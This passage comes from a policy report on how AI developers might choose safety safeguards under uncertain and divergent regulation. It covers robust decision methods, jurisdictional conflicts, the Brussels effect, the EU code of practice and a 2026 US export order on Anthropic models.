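Forecast and Minimum both drop their safeguards in a rollback, so they fail the condition. The probabilities appear only in the first half of the formula, so no value of $p$ can make either policy eligible. That leaves the board with Strict uniform and Core plus modules. Strict uniform has the higher expected score only if strict federal testing is more than 57 percent likely.

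If a light standard is 80 percent likely and the other futures share the rest, Forecast has an expected score of 81.7 and Core plus modules has 73.3. A board that keeps the floor therefore gives up 8.4 points on average to avoid leaving the public unprotected in a rollback. The board could also make Forecast's safeguards permanent. Forecast would then pass the test but score less than its current 75 in a rollback, because part of that score came from dropping the safeguards.

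### A lake with an unknown pollution threshold

Two studies have compared robust strategies with optimal ones on problems where a wrong forecast can be disastrous. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simple model of a village beside a clear lake. Development brings income but adds phosphorus to the water. If the phosphorus passes a threshold that nobody knows exactly, the lake turns cloudy, perhaps permanently.

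The lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus from one year to the next. Natural inflow adds 0.1 on average, and the village adds $L_t$. Once the concentration $X_t$ reaches the threshold, phosphorus that the lake recycles adds another 0.25 a year:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.2X_t + b_t + L_t \;\; (+\,0.25 \text{ if } X_t \ge X_{\text{crit}})$$

The village gains 1 from each unit of pollution and loses 10 for each cloudy year. It follows a rule with three settings: how much to pollute at first, how fast to increase, and how wide a safety margin to leave below the estimated threshold. It learns about the threshold as it goes, but its measurements are good only when the lake is already close to the threshold.

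Suppose evidence from neighbouring lakes puts the threshold somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, with a best estimate of about 0.8. A village that fully trusts this evidence does best by starting at a pollution level of 0.31. If the threshold is really 0.3, an average year's inflow takes the lake from 0.125 to 0.435, so it turns cloudy in the first year. Stopping all pollution would not help, because recycling and natural inflow alone would hold the concentration at about 0.44. If the threshold were 0.5, stopping would let the lake recover. Because the villagers are unsure of the threshold, they are also unsure whether they could undo a mistake.

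Lempert and Collins compared the strategy with the highest expected utility, a precautionary approach and three definitions of robustness: giving up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, performing acceptably over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. Similar strategies were the most robust by all three definitions. Robust strategies could be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough options to choose from.

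ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilt the model and ran two of the strategies for 100 simulated years. The optimal strategy beat a very cautious one by 8 points when the threshold was 0.9 but lost to it by 293 when the threshold was 0.3. If those were the only two possible thresholds, the village would need to be about 97 percent confident that the threshold was 0.9, or odds of about 37 to 1, before relying on the forecast. The 37 is only approximate, because the instructor could not reproduce the original study exactly and had to read the cautious strategy's settings off a chart. Still, the error would have to be very large for the forecast to be worth relying on if both thresholds were equally likely.

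Later work on the same lake supports the main finding, with one qualification. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse on every objective when tested under deep uncertainty. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three ways of searching for strategies. The more weight a search gave to robustness, the more robust its strategies were, but the worse they did in the individual futures used as reference points. Rules that adjusted pollution over time were more robust than fixed plans, but they did not reduce this loss in performance.

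A lake model is a good test for decision rules because researchers can check every case, but its designers built the threshold into it. Some parts of a developer's problem have a similar threshold. For example, a company whose model weights are stolen cannot get them back by improving its security afterwards. Other parts, such as filing a report in the wrong format, have no threshold.

### Climate policy and the worst 1 percent

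The second study, *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012), used a standard economic model of climate change rather than a toy model of a lake. It modified the model so that warming could permanently shut down the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. The study varied four inputs: how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how fast the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, how much damage a shutdown would do, and whether warming can cause one at all. Eleven values for each of the first three, and a yes or no for the last, gave 2,662 equally likely futures.

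They had a technical reason for not using Wald's rule. Some of the inputs had very high values with very low probabilities, so a larger sample kept turning up a worse worst case. A planner using the rule would have changed policy whenever the computer drew more futures. The researchers instead averaged over the worst 1 percent of outcomes, which settles down as the sample grows. They then combined that average, $E[W_{0.01}]$, with the ordinary expected value $E[W]$ in two ways. The "limited degree of confidence" criterion is a weighted average:

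$$\max\; \beta\,E[W] + (1-\beta)\,E[W_{0.01}]$$

Here $\beta$ is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. With full confidence the planner maximises expected value, and with none the planner looks only at the worst 1 percent. "Safety first" maximises expected value on condition that the worst 1 percent stays above a chosen level:

$$\max\; E[W] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[W_{0.01}] \ge W^*$$

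A planner with full confidence cut emissions by about 15 percent in 2015 and 40 percent in 2100. The threat to the Atlantic currents made almost no difference to that plan. A planner with no confidence started with cuts above 20 percent and reached about 80 percent by 2100.

The more cautious strategies provided most of the protection against the worst outcomes with little loss of expected utility. On a scale where 0 and 100 were the worst and best results without any emission cuts, expected utility varied by at most about three points across all the strategies, while the average of the worst 1 percent of outcomes varied by as much as 20. A planner had to give up a lot of expected utility for a small further improvement only at the most cautious end. The two criteria also produced practically the same set of strategies, so a planner could choose whichever was easier to explain.

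Of the strategies compared, the optimal one did best if the climate responded weakly to carbon dioxide and worst if it responded strongly. McInerney and colleagues define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases, and they leave decision-makers to judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. Which cases count as the worst 1 percent still depends on the probabilities assumed at the start, so planning for those cases offers limited protection if the probabilities are badly wrong.

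The draft chapter from CCSP cites similar reasoning from Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The Fed had leaned towards policies that limit the risk of deflation, even though most standard models did not predict any. He explained that a slightly less effective policy may be preferable if it does little harm when the models turn out to be wrong.

The confidence criterion also applies to the developer's table if each policy's worst score replaces the worst 1 percent. If a light standard is 60 percent likely and the other futures share the rest, Forecast's expected score is 1.7 points higher than that of Core plus modules, but its worst score is 30 points lower. A board would need at least about 95 percent confidence in the 60 percent figure to choose Forecast. If a light standard were 80 percent likely, 78 percent confidence in that figure would be enough.

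### What favours each approach

The break-evens for the lake and the developer have the same form. Let $G$ be what a forecast-tuned policy gains over a robust one when the forecast is right, and $D$ what it loses, on average, when the forecast is wrong. The forecast-tuned policy has the higher expected value when the forecast's probability exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{D}{G+D}$$

For the developer, $G$ is 15 and $D$ is 18⅓, so $p^*$ is 55 percent. For the lake, $G$ is 8 and $D$ is 293, so $p^*$ is 97 percent. Four conditions determine which approach does better, and three of them do so through this formula.

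The exception is the depth of the uncertainty, which affects how well anyone can tell which side of $p^*$ they are on. CCSP describes an attempt to estimate the probability that a carbon tax would bring net benefits, in which different versions of one climate model gave answers from 15 to 95 percent. A planner with that range can't tell whether the probability is above or below a break-even of 55 percent. But deep uncertainty does not always favour a robust policy. If a developer's advisers put the chance of a light standard anywhere between 60 and 90 percent, all of them should still choose Forecast on expected value, because even the lowest estimate is above the break-even.

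$D$ depends on the size of the possible loss, and it is smaller if the developer can reverse its decision. Suppose the board is planning for four years and could switch from Forecast to Core plus modules after one year at no cost. It would then suffer only a quarter of the loss in a demanding future, so Forecast would be worth choosing as long as the chance of such a future was below 63 percent, instead of 30 percent. If a wrong forecast causes irreversible harm, reacting quickly does not reduce $D$.

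A board can choose a robust policy only if its options include one. Without Core plus modules, no policy in the table keeps its regret at or below 20 in every scenario. Wald's and Savage's rules would both pick Strict uniform, which scores 35 points less than Forecast under a light standard, while Laplace's rule would narrowly pick Forecast. Forecast would beat Strict uniform if a light standard were more than 22 percent likely. If a board's only alternative to the forecast is to follow the strictest rules everywhere, it may be right to bet on the forecast, but it should first ask its staff whether they can design a better policy.

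The company pays for flexibility in every future, so this cost raises $G$ and lowers $D$. It is probably easier to estimate than the chance that a law will pass. Engineers can say how much work it takes to maintain two versions of a reporting process, and a board could ask them before it commissions another forecast.

These conditions differ from one part of a safety policy to another, so a developer does not need a single approach for all of it. It can fit the format of its reports to the law it expects, since it can correct a mistake in a few weeks. It has much more reason to choose a robust policy for containment and the security of weights, where an error could be permanent and would mostly harm other people. Outside tests fall in between. A mistake there could delay a release, which would cost the company money, but it could recover.

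### Does every choice imply probabilities?

Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object that nobody can avoid using them. Under fairly general conditions, if no alternative or mixture of alternatives could improve on a choice, that choice maximises expected value for some set of probabilities. A board that picks Core plus modules over Forecast acts as if the chance of a demanding future were at least 30 percent, assuming that strict testing and fragmented rules are equally likely. If the directors believe the chance is 10 percent, they are giving up 10 points on average. On this view, they would do better to state their probabilities and let colleagues criticise those estimates.

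A rule that ignores probabilities can also let an option the board would never take change its choice between two others. In the version of the example where Core plus modules scores 10 points lower, its maximum regret is 25, against 35 for Strict uniform, so it wins under Savage's rule. Suppose the board then considers a third policy of building the whole company around government testing, which scores 100 under strict federal testing and zero in every other future. Nobody would choose this policy, but it raises the best available score under strict testing from 85 to 100, which raises the maximum regret of Core plus modules to 40. The maximum regret of Strict uniform stays at 35, so Strict uniform now wins.

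Defenders of robustness can accept the mathematics and still reject the recommended procedure. Choosing Core plus modules over Forecast implies only that the chance of a demanding future is at least 30 percent. A director who puts it at 35 percent and another who puts it at 90 percent can therefore vote for the same policy, as in the study of carbon taxes and subsidies. A board can also adopt part of the Bayesian approach by asking, before it votes, whether it believes the probability its choice implies.

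The reversal under Savage's rule is a defect with only a partial remedy. Analysts can leave out options that nobody would seriously consider, although people may disagree about which those are. Using regret to find weak policies is safer than using it to make the final choice. Similarly, CCSP treats robustness in general as a way to rule out unreasonable choices, which often leaves several reasonable ones.

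### Is the set of futures arbitrary?

A critic can also object to how the table divides the futures. Suppose the team splits the light federal standard into four versions with different expiry dates, and every policy scores the same under each. The world hasn't changed, but light standards now make up four of the seven futures. Forecast's average rises to 72.1 and the average for Core plus modules rises to only 71.4, so Forecast becomes the choice under Laplace's rule. The domain criterion has the same weakness because it also counts futures.

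Duplicate futures don't change which policy Wald's and Savage's rules choose, but adding a single new future can. A law might forbid developers to use different safeguards in different places. If Core plus modules scored 30 under that law and Strict uniform scored 80, the maximum regret of Core plus modules would rise from 15 to 50, and Strict uniform would become the better choice. Core plus modules does so well in the example partly because the example includes no such law.

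The best reply is that forecasters have the same difficulty. They have to list the possible futures before assigning probabilities, and any future they leave out gets a probability of zero. Break-even figures also avoid the problem of duplicates, because the combined probability of all versions of the light standard has to exceed 55 percent before Forecast is the better policy, however many versions the team lists. Neither reply helps with a future that nobody has imagined.

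### Sniedovich's criticism of info-gap theory

The sharpest technical attack on robustness concerns a different method, info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. An info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate $\hat u$ of some unknown quantity. It then asks how far the truth could lie from the estimate before a policy misses its target $r_c$. If $U(\alpha,\hat u)$ contains every value within a distance $\alpha$ of the estimate, the robustness of policy $a$ is

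$$\hat\alpha(a) = \max\{\alpha : V(a,u) \ge r_c \text{ for every } u \in U(\alpha,\hat u)\}$$

Info-gap decision theory treats the policy with the largest $\hat\alpha$ as the most robust. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011) calls it a "voodoo decision theory". Its advocates recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess and the true value is no more likely to be near it than far from it. But the method examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate, so it can favour a policy that does well there and badly almost everywhere else.

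Suppose a developer expects twelve months' notice of a testing law, but the actual notice could be anywhere from zero to 18 months. One plan works whenever the notice is at least nine months. A second fails only when the notice is between ten and eleven months, because the tests would then fall in its auditor's busiest season. Info-gap decision theory ranks the first plan higher because it tolerates an error of three months in the estimate, while the second tolerates an error of only one. But the second plan works across 94 percent of the possible range, compared with half for the first.

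One reply is that estimates are rarely worthless. Hall and Harvey, who used info-gap in 2009, assumed that values become less likely the further they lie from the estimate, in which case it makes sense to search outwards from the estimate. Sniedovich answers that Ben-Haim's theory contains no such assumption, and that adding one contradicts the claim that the method works without likelihoods. He seems right about the theory as its advocates usually state it. The method is still useful to someone who has a decent estimate and wants to know how wrong it can safely be.

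The choice of method may matter less in practice than this dispute suggests. Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap and RDM to the same climate problem in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*. According to a draft abstract that Sniedovich reproduces, the two methods gave similar but not identical recommendations. Sniedovich objects that the uncertain quantities took only 2,662 combinations of values, so the researchers could have checked every one.

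RDM avoids most of this criticism because its analysts sample the whole range of each uncertainty and don't need a central estimate. The problem would return if those ranges were too narrow.

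## Meeting different rules in different places, and the cost of the shared minimum

The score tables represent each regulatory future as a single set of rules. But under fragmented rules, a developer faces several sets at once and has to decide which safeguards to apply to which customers.

Suppose it sells one model in three jurisdictions. A requires safeguards 1 to 6, B requires 4 to 8, and C requires 5, 6 and 9. If $R_A$, $R_B$ and $R_C$ are the sets of required safeguards, then

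$$R_A \cap R_B \cap R_C = \{5,6\} \qquad\qquad R_A \cup R_B \cup R_C = \{1,2,\dots,9\}$$

The shared minimum is two safeguards, and a model that satisfied every rule would need nine.

### Four designs

The developer could apply the strictest rules everywhere, which here means all nine safeguards for all customers. It could sell separate versions, each with exactly the safeguards that local law requires. It could keep a common core and add local requirements. For example, if it identified safeguards 5, 6 and 7 through its own risk assessment, plus a tenth that no law mentions, those four would form the core. Or it could promise only the shared minimum, safeguards 5 and 6, and do more only where the law requires it.

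The table counts the safeguards that customers would get under each design, including customers in a fourth place, D, that has no rules:

| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest everywhere | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Separate versions | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Common core with local additions | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Shared minimum | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In A, B and C, the shared minimum and separate versions protect people equally well, because the company must follow local law either way. The two differ only in D, and only if the company leaves D out when it calculates the minimum, since including D makes the minimum empty. Adding a market can shrink the minimum but never enlarge it, so a company that promises only the shared minimum may promise less as it expands. If C stopped requiring safeguard 5, for example, the promise would fall from two safeguards to one, although A and B would still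 require both.

Applying the strictest rules everywhere is expensive, since the company pays for nine safeguards even where some do little good. But the company has only one procedure to run and doesn't need to know where its customers are. This design works if the company can afford to meet every duty and none of the duties conflict. It also spreads bad rules. If B's legislature requires a useless test, customers in A and C pay for it too.

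Offering separate versions saves money on safeguards but adds administrative costs, because the company has to build, test and document each version and sort its customers correctly. This is manageable for an on-screen notice but works badly against misuse. Someone in A can disguise their location to use the version sold in D, and a person planning an attack has more reason to do so than anyone else.

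In most places, a common core costs more than separate versions, and it depends on the company's judgement of risk. If safeguard 3 turns out to be the one that matters, customers in B, C and D will not have it. The design also works only if local additions leave the core intact, and a law can make that impossible. For example, Anthropic keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. A privacy law that limited storage to a week would weaken that safeguard wherever the law applied.

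The shared minimum is the cheapest promise to keep. It fails when a serious risk falls outside the laws that happen to overlap.

### Why training is harder to vary than release

A developer can change the terms of release in one jurisdiction without changing the model itself. It can switch off a feature, restrict who may open an account, or put a stricter filter between the model and its users. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the example of Tesla, which used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe after a 2018 rule change and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

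Safeguards applied during training become part of the model. Suppose jurisdiction B requires developers to remove detailed texts about dangerous viruses from the training data. A developer that wanted to sell a model with that knowledge in jurisdiction A and one without it in B would have to train two models. It would also have to evaluate each one separately, because a test result for one may not hold for the other.

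Siegmann and Anderljung call training separate models for different jurisdictions "early forking". They expect it to be expensive because a developer pays most of a model's cost before it has any customers, and can then serve each additional customer at little extra cost. A developer that trains two models loses much of that advantage. Splitting at fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adjusts a finished model, has an intermediate cost because the versions can share all the earlier training.

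Some safeguards cannot vary by place. Containment during training protects people before the model is sold anywhere, and weights stolen from a poorly guarded data centre in one country can harm people in another, however strict the second country's rules are.

Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profit a company would make outside the EU from selling its EU-compliant product there with the profit from a separate version. Leaving out some smaller costs, one product is the better choice when

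$$R_1 - V_1 > R_2 - V_2 - F - D$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the revenues from the single product and the separate version, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the running costs of compliance. $F$ is the fixed cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' laws, and $D$ is the cost of maintaining two products.

Suppose the compliant model would earn $950 million outside Europe and cost $30 million to keep compliant. A separate model would earn $1 billion there and have $10 million in running costs and $5 million in fixed costs. The company would net $920 million from the single model, or $985 million minus the duplication cost $D$ from the separate one, so it should sell one model whenever $D$ is more than $65 million. A second filter setting would probably cost far less than that, and a second large training run far more.

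The formula covers only profit, so it leaves out the people a weaker version would put at risk. But it explains why one jurisdiction's rule on training can govern a model everywhere, and why a developer that cannot accept the rule may leave that market rather than build a second model.

### When one government forbids what another requires

A "strictest everywhere" policy depends on rules running along a single scale from lax to strict. Suppose one government requires developers to publish the full results of their tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, so that outside researchers can check them. Another forbids publication because the results would help attackers. Each rule is a strict safety measure, but a company subject to both cannot obey one without breaking the other.

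Separate versions do not help, because anyone in B can read what the company publishes in A. The company could ask A to accept a summary or a confidential filing with the regulator instead. If A refuses, the company has to give up one market or break a law. Siegmann and Anderljung set this problem aside by assuming that a product that complies with EU law also complies with every other law, and they acknowledge that incompatible rules would undermine the effect they describe.

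On 21 August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*). He warned that a company may break American law if it censors Americans or weakens Americans' encryption to satisfy a foreign government. He was particularly concerned that companies would simplify their work by "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions", and suggested that imposing a foreign country's legal requirements on consumers outside that country might itself be an unfair practice.

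The letter concerns speech and encryption rather than AI safety, and it states one official's reading of the law, which a court might reject. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons bears little resemblance to what Ferguson describes. But the resemblance would be much closer if a developer restricted its model's political answers to satisfy a European regulator and applied the same restrictions in the United States.

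Separate versions failed in a different way on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an American export control order that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to switch off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

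Siegmann and Anderljung had expected companies to identify customers cheaply, for instance by checking the IP address, which shows roughly where a user's connection is. That is reasonable for a rule about territory, but it does not show whether a user in Chicago is a US citizen. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

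Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that Anthropic had limited a preview of Mythos to about 200 organisations, and that two of them, Dragos and Cisco, still had some access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not. Britain asked for an exemption, but Washington put the chance of one at zero, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. The European Commission also complained, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

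The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. ENISA waited longer for the stronger model, Mythos 5. It was testing the model by 10 September and had already received OpenAI's latest models (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)).

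The rule was aimed at foreigners, but it cut Americans off from Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. If the order had lasted into August, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the hypothetical conflict between an American suspension and a European demand for access could have become real.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In the de facto form, companies apply the rules to products they sell elsewhere, although no law there requires it. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law. A developer shows the de facto effect when it follows the strictest rules everywhere because Europe has them.

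Bradford lists five conditions that make it likely:

- The market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- The government has the expertise and power to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Buyers and sellers cannot easily escape the rules by going elsewhere. European consumers, for example, are unlikely to emigrate to get a different chatbot.
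- Splitting the product into compliant and non-compliant versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung applied these conditions to the AI Act when it was still a proposal, and made some of them more precise. They added market concentration to market size. If a few large companies dominate an industry, they can adopt the strict standard together without losing business to a laxer rival. Large technology companies, including Google and Facebook, did this when they applied an EU code on hate speech worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung also point out that customers abroad may pay more for a product that meets EU rules if they take compliance as a sign of quality. They restated the fifth condition as the comparison of profits above.

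They tentatively concluded that a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act. For general-purpose models, they thought it likely in some cases, depending on whether the final Act covered such models, which it now does, and whether compliance required early forking. They expected less influence on China, because its leading technology companies mostly did not operate abroad and those that did already sold different products there.

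The effect is incomplete even in its most familiar example. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study in which 58 percent of popular websites offered Americans both rights. That is a lot of voluntary compliance, but the other 42 percent did not offer both.

If this theory is right about how much the cost of splitting a product matters, European rules about training should spread further than those about release. Developers' conduct in 2025 and 2026 provides a partial test.

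### Who signed, who refused and what stayed out of Europe

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories and one company that had signed only one chapter.

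| Developer | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed the whole code |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Declined |
| Large Chinese developers | Not on the list |

Some companies signed the EU's code of practice reluctantly. Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. xAI praised the part of the code that promotes safety but called the other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Because xAI refused to sign the parts on transparency and copyright, it has to show by other means that it meets those duties.

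The law still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in another way. Meta did accept a separate European code, on labelling content made with AI, in August 2026, according to De Biase (2026) in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

Signing the EU code of practice had practical advantages. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) noted that companies that declined would lose the legal certainty that signing brings. These are reasons to follow the code in Europe, but they do not show that any company changed a product for customers outside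 Europe, which a de facto Brussels effect would require.

OpenAI's conduct is hard to interpret for the same reason. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes the company's July 2026 account of how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. OpenAI may be applying a common core that satisfies a European rule, but the code may also resemble what OpenAI does partly because its drafters started from what leading companies were doing. The Commission itself describes the safety chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices". California also asks for some of the same things. To isolate Europe's influence, one would need to find a safeguard that only Europe requires and that OpenAI also applies elsewhere.

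Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is a clearer case, and it counts against a worldwide effect. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not launch the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. It had proposed introducing a solution over 18 months.

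The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account. He said that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, that nothing in the Act stopped it from introducing new products, and that the decision was Apple's alone (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The dispute leaves it unclear whether Apple could have complied at a reasonable cost. Apple had now delayed its AI features in Europe twice, and this time it gave no date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

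Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* says that Europeans would still get the assistant on Macs and on the company's headset. Apple could divide its product by device as well as by country, so it had little reason to apply the European rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung had guessed in 2022 that much of the Digital Markets Act would not have a strong effect outside Europe. However, this case concerns competition law, and a safety rule that applied to model training would be harder to confine to one region.

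The clearest case in these two years of one government's rule changing a frontier model for everyone came from Washington. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect American rules to be stricter than European ones. The June order had this effect because Anthropic is an American company that could not sort its users in time, and it ended in a negotiation. It did not depend on American rules being consistently stricter. A developer planning for divergent rules should therefore consider which government has jurisdiction over its headquarters, as well as which has the largest market or the strictest statute.

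### What the shared minimum costs

No law requires the tenth safeguard in the example, so a company that promises only the shared minimum is free to drop it. Real safeguards can be in the same position. Anthropic described keeping data for 30 days as part of its own strategy against jailbreaks, and conceded that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Before launching Fable 5, it also spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. A company that promised only what every jurisdiction demands would have no reason to promise either measure.

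Lawyers dispute whether European law covers internal tests, so a minimum that counted only clear legal duties would leave out containment of those tests. The Hugging Face breach showed that containment matters.

The shared minimum also depends on the least demanding government. In August, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. By the end of September, Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the EU with the United States. A developer that counted the US federal government among its jurisdictions would find few or no requirements common to both, however strict Europe became.

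Rivals may also respond to a weak promise. When several developers do more than the law requires, a company that does only the minimum stands out. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that in June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for a voluntary White House review, and officials publicly pressed Meta to do the same. The officials could point to Meta's competitors as an example, which would have been impossible if every developer had done only what the law required.

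That is evidence of pressure on one company, and pressure may fail. There is less evidence of the opposite effect, in which one developer's weak promise leads others to weaken theirs. GovAI fears that companies will use Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse, but that isn't evidence that any have. Such weakening is plausible mainly because several developers already have clauses tied to what their rivals do.

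Lawmakers also copy existing practice, as GovAI observed of the Californian, New York and European laws, and state laws may in turn shape a federal one. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) quotes the lawyer Omer Tene, who expects new momentum for federal rules that draw on models from California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's AI law, won a seat in Congress in November. Tene made his prediction the day after the election, but if he is right, a company's policy could shape a state law and, through it, a national standard.

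A developer that promises only the shared minimum can therefore help to bring about a weak law. Suppose lawmakers starting from nothing would require $N$ safeguards, but give some weight $k$ to the number $P$ that companies already use:

$$L = (1-k)\,N + k\,P$$

If $N$ is 8 and $k$ is one half, the law will require seven safeguards if companies already use six, but only five if they use two. If the companies that started with two then do only what the law requires, the next revision will require 6.5 and the one after it 7.25. The law catches up eventually, but if the legislature revises it every two years, the third version will come four years after the first, and frontier models can change a great deal in that time.

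Weak practice can also lead to stricter laws. If a poorly protected model causes a disaster, legislators may demand ten safeguards instead of five. In the formula, $k$ would then be negative. There is better evidence that lawmakers borrow from companies than about how they react to companies that do very little, so a developer should not assume that a low standard will keep the law lenient.

The simpler stress tests also leave out this effect, because they treat the law as independent of the developer's policy. A team could add a rule that links the company's practice to the next law, and test it with $k$ positive, zero and negative. The Minimum policy might then look worse, because the board would have to count the people whom a weaker law leaves unprotected across all developers.

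Developers also shape the law openly. In its June statement, Anthropic argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models, proposed later that summer, is similar, though this does not prove that the statement influenced the bill. The statement shows that a company can ask for stronger law while objecting to a particular use of government power.

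### The case for the shared minimum

The plainest argument for meeting different rules in different places is cost. Fewer safeguards cost less, and some become more expensive as a company gains users. Siegmann and Anderljung cite content moderation, for which Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people according to a 2021 report. A small developer that had to match the strictest rules everywhere might never reach the market. The GDPR offers only weak evidence on this point. Interviews with German start-ups did not settle whether it had helped or hindered innovation, while other researchers found that it favoured large companies.

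Promising less also reduces legal exposure, because each safeguard a company announces is another promise it could break. SB 53 makes published promises binding, and the FTC letter cites two decades of action against companies that broke their promises on privacy or data security. Going beyond the minimum also does not guarantee good relations with a government. Anthropic believed that Fable 5 had far more effective safeguards than any earlier model, but the government still issued the export order.

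However, this argument is about promises, and a company can apply a safeguard without promising it. A cautious legal department might recommend using six safeguards but publishing only two. That would protect the public as well as publishing all six, as long as the company kept using them. But outsiders could not tell if it stopped using the unpublished ones, and lawmakers and rivals could copy only the two published ones.

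The shared minimum also has the advantage of consistency. The company makes the same promise to everyone, so no customer can complain that its written policy treats them worse than a customer abroad. Such complaints can do damage. Siegmann and Anderljung note that critics attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. But the safeguards customers actually receive would still differ with local law. In the example, customers in A would get six and those in C three. A common core does more to avoid a double standard because it raises the level of protection where the law is weakest.

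The most persuasive defence is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work best. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of controls because they were too rigid for future models. If every developer had adopted the strictest available rules in 2023, the industry might have spent years perfecting measures that later models made useless. The Brussels effect increases this danger because a badly designed European rule would spread along with the good ones. Waiting may also give governments time to agree. Smith thinks the midterms could bring closer ties between the United States and Europe, and a common standard would raise the shared minimum without any company having to go first.

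But developers learn about safeguards by using them. If they all stop at safeguards 5 and 6, nobody will discover whether safeguard 7 prevents attacks or only inconveniences customers. A developer that wants to keep its options open could try the extra safeguards on one model, publish their costs and what they caught, and say that it may replace them. That way, it wouldn't commit to a standard too early or treat two safeguards as enough in the meantime.

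## Planning changes in advance with signposts and triggers

A developer that expects to add or drop safeguards over the next few years can decide now what would prompt each change. If it waits for the news, it will have to choose under pressure, and some options may already be gone. The Core plus modules policy especially depends on this planning, because the developer has to know when to add a local module and when to remove one.

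### Dynamic Adaptive Planning

Warren Walker and two colleagues outlined Dynamic Adaptive Planning in 2001. It builds on RAND's Assumption-Based Planning and adds triggers, the signpost values at which planners make a change they have already prepared. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, describe five steps:

1. Define success and the constraints on the plan.
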